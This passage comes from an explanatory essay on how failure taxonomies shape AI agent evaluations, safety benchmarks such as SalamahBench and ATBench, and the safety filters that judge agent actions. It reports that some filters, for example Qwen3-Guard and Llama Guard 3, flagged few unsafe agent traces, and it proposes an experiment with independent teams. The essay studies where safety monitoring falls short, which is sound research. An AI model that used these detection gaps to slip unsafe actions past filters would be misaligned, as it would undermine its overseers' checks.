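The plain reruns may also have been a weak comparison. The 499 failures they didn't repair should have had three attempts each, or 1,497, but the researchers recorded only 1,021 model calls for all the reruns. Either the records are incomplete or many attempts ended before an agent did any work. The researchers also told the agents to give "only the final answer" and a note about what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged them from searching.

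A success after a repair doesn't prove that the repair worked, either. When the researchers reran 54 successful runs without changing anything, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In another case, a system had to calculate how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but couldn't find the weather records. On a rerun, it gave an answer of 30 per cent based on general knowledge, admitted that it lacked the evidence, and passed. ChatDev's three extra tasks are hard to interpret for the same reason.

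### What safety tests leave out

Developers of safety tests often begin with a taxonomy of hazards and then collect requests for each category. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a widely used list of 12 hazards, including violent crime, hate speech, privacy and defamation. Some content filters, which are models that detect harmful requests or answers, use the list too. For example, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard report their results in MLCommons categories.

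*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the MLCommons list to test the safety of Arabic language models. It has 8,270 harmful requests, each in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. It leaves out one category, unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Under the MLCommons guidelines, such advice may be safe if the model tells the user to consult a professional, and current filters can't judge this reliably. A model could therefore give dangerous medical advice without lowering its score.

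The decision is understandable, since unreliable scores would also mislead people. But it means that the limits of today's filters determine what the test covers. Developers who use the test to decide which filters need work will have no score that shows this weakness.

Abdelnasser and colleagues also had to fit material from older tests into the new categories. One of these tests, X-Safety, mixes kinds of harm with methods of attack, such as asking a model to play a role. Ten of its 14 categories went under "Others". A filter had labelled another set of requests "politically sensitive topics", and after inspecting them, the researchers moved them to defamation. They may have judged the individual requests correctly, but a model's handling of political subjects now affects its defamation score, and the new test has no separate score for politics.

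Li and colleagues' taxonomy influences ATBench even more, because their software writes each unsafe trace to match categories chosen from it. The software also writes a safe version of the same scenario, in which the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly. Writing traces to match categories ensures that the test includes rare dangers. But the software isn't designed to produce failures missing from the taxonomy, so a high score is no evidence that a filter would catch them.

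### Filters under an unfamiliar policy

In *Llama Guard* (2023), Hakan Inan and colleagues at Meta tested how well a filter applies rules it did not learn in training. They used a filter trained on Meta's categories to judge requests that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the filter scored 0.837 without any adjustment and 0.847 when its prompt contained OpenAI's category names. Adding descriptions and examples raised the score to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own filter. In this case, the unfamiliar policy caused only a modest loss, and the descriptions and examples made up for it.

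Filters built for conversations are harder to adapt to ATBench, because they have to judge the actions of agents. Of the 497 unsafe traces, Qwen3-Guard flagged two, Llama Guard 3 flagged about 4 per cent and Llama Guard 4 flagged 31 per cent. AgentDoG, a filter whose developers use ATBench's taxonomy, flagged 89 per cent.

The taxonomy probably explains little of that gap. ShieldAgent was designed to check agents against other safety policies, yet it flagged 81 per cent of the unsafe traces. Its overall accuracy was 62.5 per cent, close to AgentDoG's 64.0, and both filters flagged more than half of the safe traces. Being built to check agents' actions seems to matter more here than being trained on the test's categories. Training the same filter twice on the same traces, once with each of two taxonomies, would separate the two effects.

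### What investigators look for

Safety researchers use the phrase "what you look for is what you find" to describe how a classification influences an investigation. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel introduced it in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), a study of eight accident investigation manuals. They examined the assumptions in each manual about how accidents happen, the factors it covered, and how it organised an investigation.

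All eight manuals relied on what the researchers call complex linear models. In these models, an accident results from a combination of failures and weak defences that an investigator can trace back from the harm. The Swiss cheese model behind HFACS is one of them. The manuals generally directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information.

Lundberg and colleagues argue that the causes investigators find will reflect the assumptions in their manual. They also argue that "what you find is what you fix", because each cause tends to become a specific problem for someone to correct. The manual's assumptions can therefore determine the repair.

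In the flight case, an investigator using a linear accident model would look for the part that failed, and might settle on the fee service or the agent's misreading. Another investigator might ask how normal behaviour combined to cause the harm. They might find that the fee tool always returns an empty field for free changes and that developers had taught the agent to avoid needless questions, both of which usually work well. This investigator would be more likely to suggest changing how the tool reports outages than using a better model.

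The argument is persuasive, but the manuals are limited evidence for it. They show what organisations tell investigators to look for, but not what investigators would have found with different instructions. To find that out, researchers would have to have investigators with different manuals analyse the same accidents. Experienced investigators may also notice causes that their manual omits.

In a later study, *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), the same three researchers interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden. Many investigations stopped at causes that already had a practical remedy. The available remedies can therefore determine which causes investigators report, as well as the other way around. A better taxonomy would not solve this if the organisation still wanted only findings it could act on.

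### The case for a shared, imperfect scheme

A flawed common taxonomy is arguably still better than none, because it makes results comparable. For SalamahBench, Abdelnasser and colleagues compared six existing Arabic datasets under the MLCommons categories and found that none covered the sexual exploitation of children and only one covered defamation. These gaps would have been much harder to see with six separate lists of categories. Stable categories, even imperfect ones, also let them find that some models became less safe for particular hazards when the same requests were in a regional variety of Arabic, a change that was not visible in the overall score.

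Even so, the experiments with advisors showed that a shared category name doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Researchers can get most of the benefits of a shared scheme without letting it determine all their findings. They can publish the traces so that others can relabel them, describe failures that fit no category, and list any categories they removed and why. These steps take extra time, but much less than collecting the failures again.

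### An experiment with two taxonomies

The choice of taxonomy has a well-established effect on failure counts. When Beesetty tested two categories in a different order, the most common failure changed in eleven of twelve models. The effect on test coverage is also clear, because researchers document which hazards they include. It is plausible but unproven that the choice of taxonomy also leads developers to make worse repairs or investigators to identify different causes.

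An experiment could test whether the choice of taxonomy shapes later findings by giving 24 independent teams the traces of the same 200 failed runs from one agent system. Eight teams, chosen at random, would also receive MAST, eight would receive a taxonomy based on the system's components, such as its memory, tools and payment step, and the other eight would receive no taxonomy. With the same time and budget, each team would report the most important causes of failure, write tests for them and make one repair.

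Evaluators who didn't know which taxonomy a team had used would judge the reported causes and run each repaired system several times on new tasks. They would run the unrepaired system equally often to measure how many tasks it solves by luck. The experiment needs many teams because repairs will differ even between teams that use the same taxonomy. If repairs differed as much within the three groups as between them, the choice of taxonomy would probably matter less than the skill of the team.

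The organisers could also include ten runs with a failure that only one of the two taxonomies covers, and ten with a serious failure that neither covers. If teams whose taxonomy covers the first failure found it more often, that would be direct evidence that people are more likely to find failures they are looking for. If teams without a taxonomy were the most likely to find the failure that neither covers, the taxonomies would be making the other teams less likely to notice failures outside their categories.
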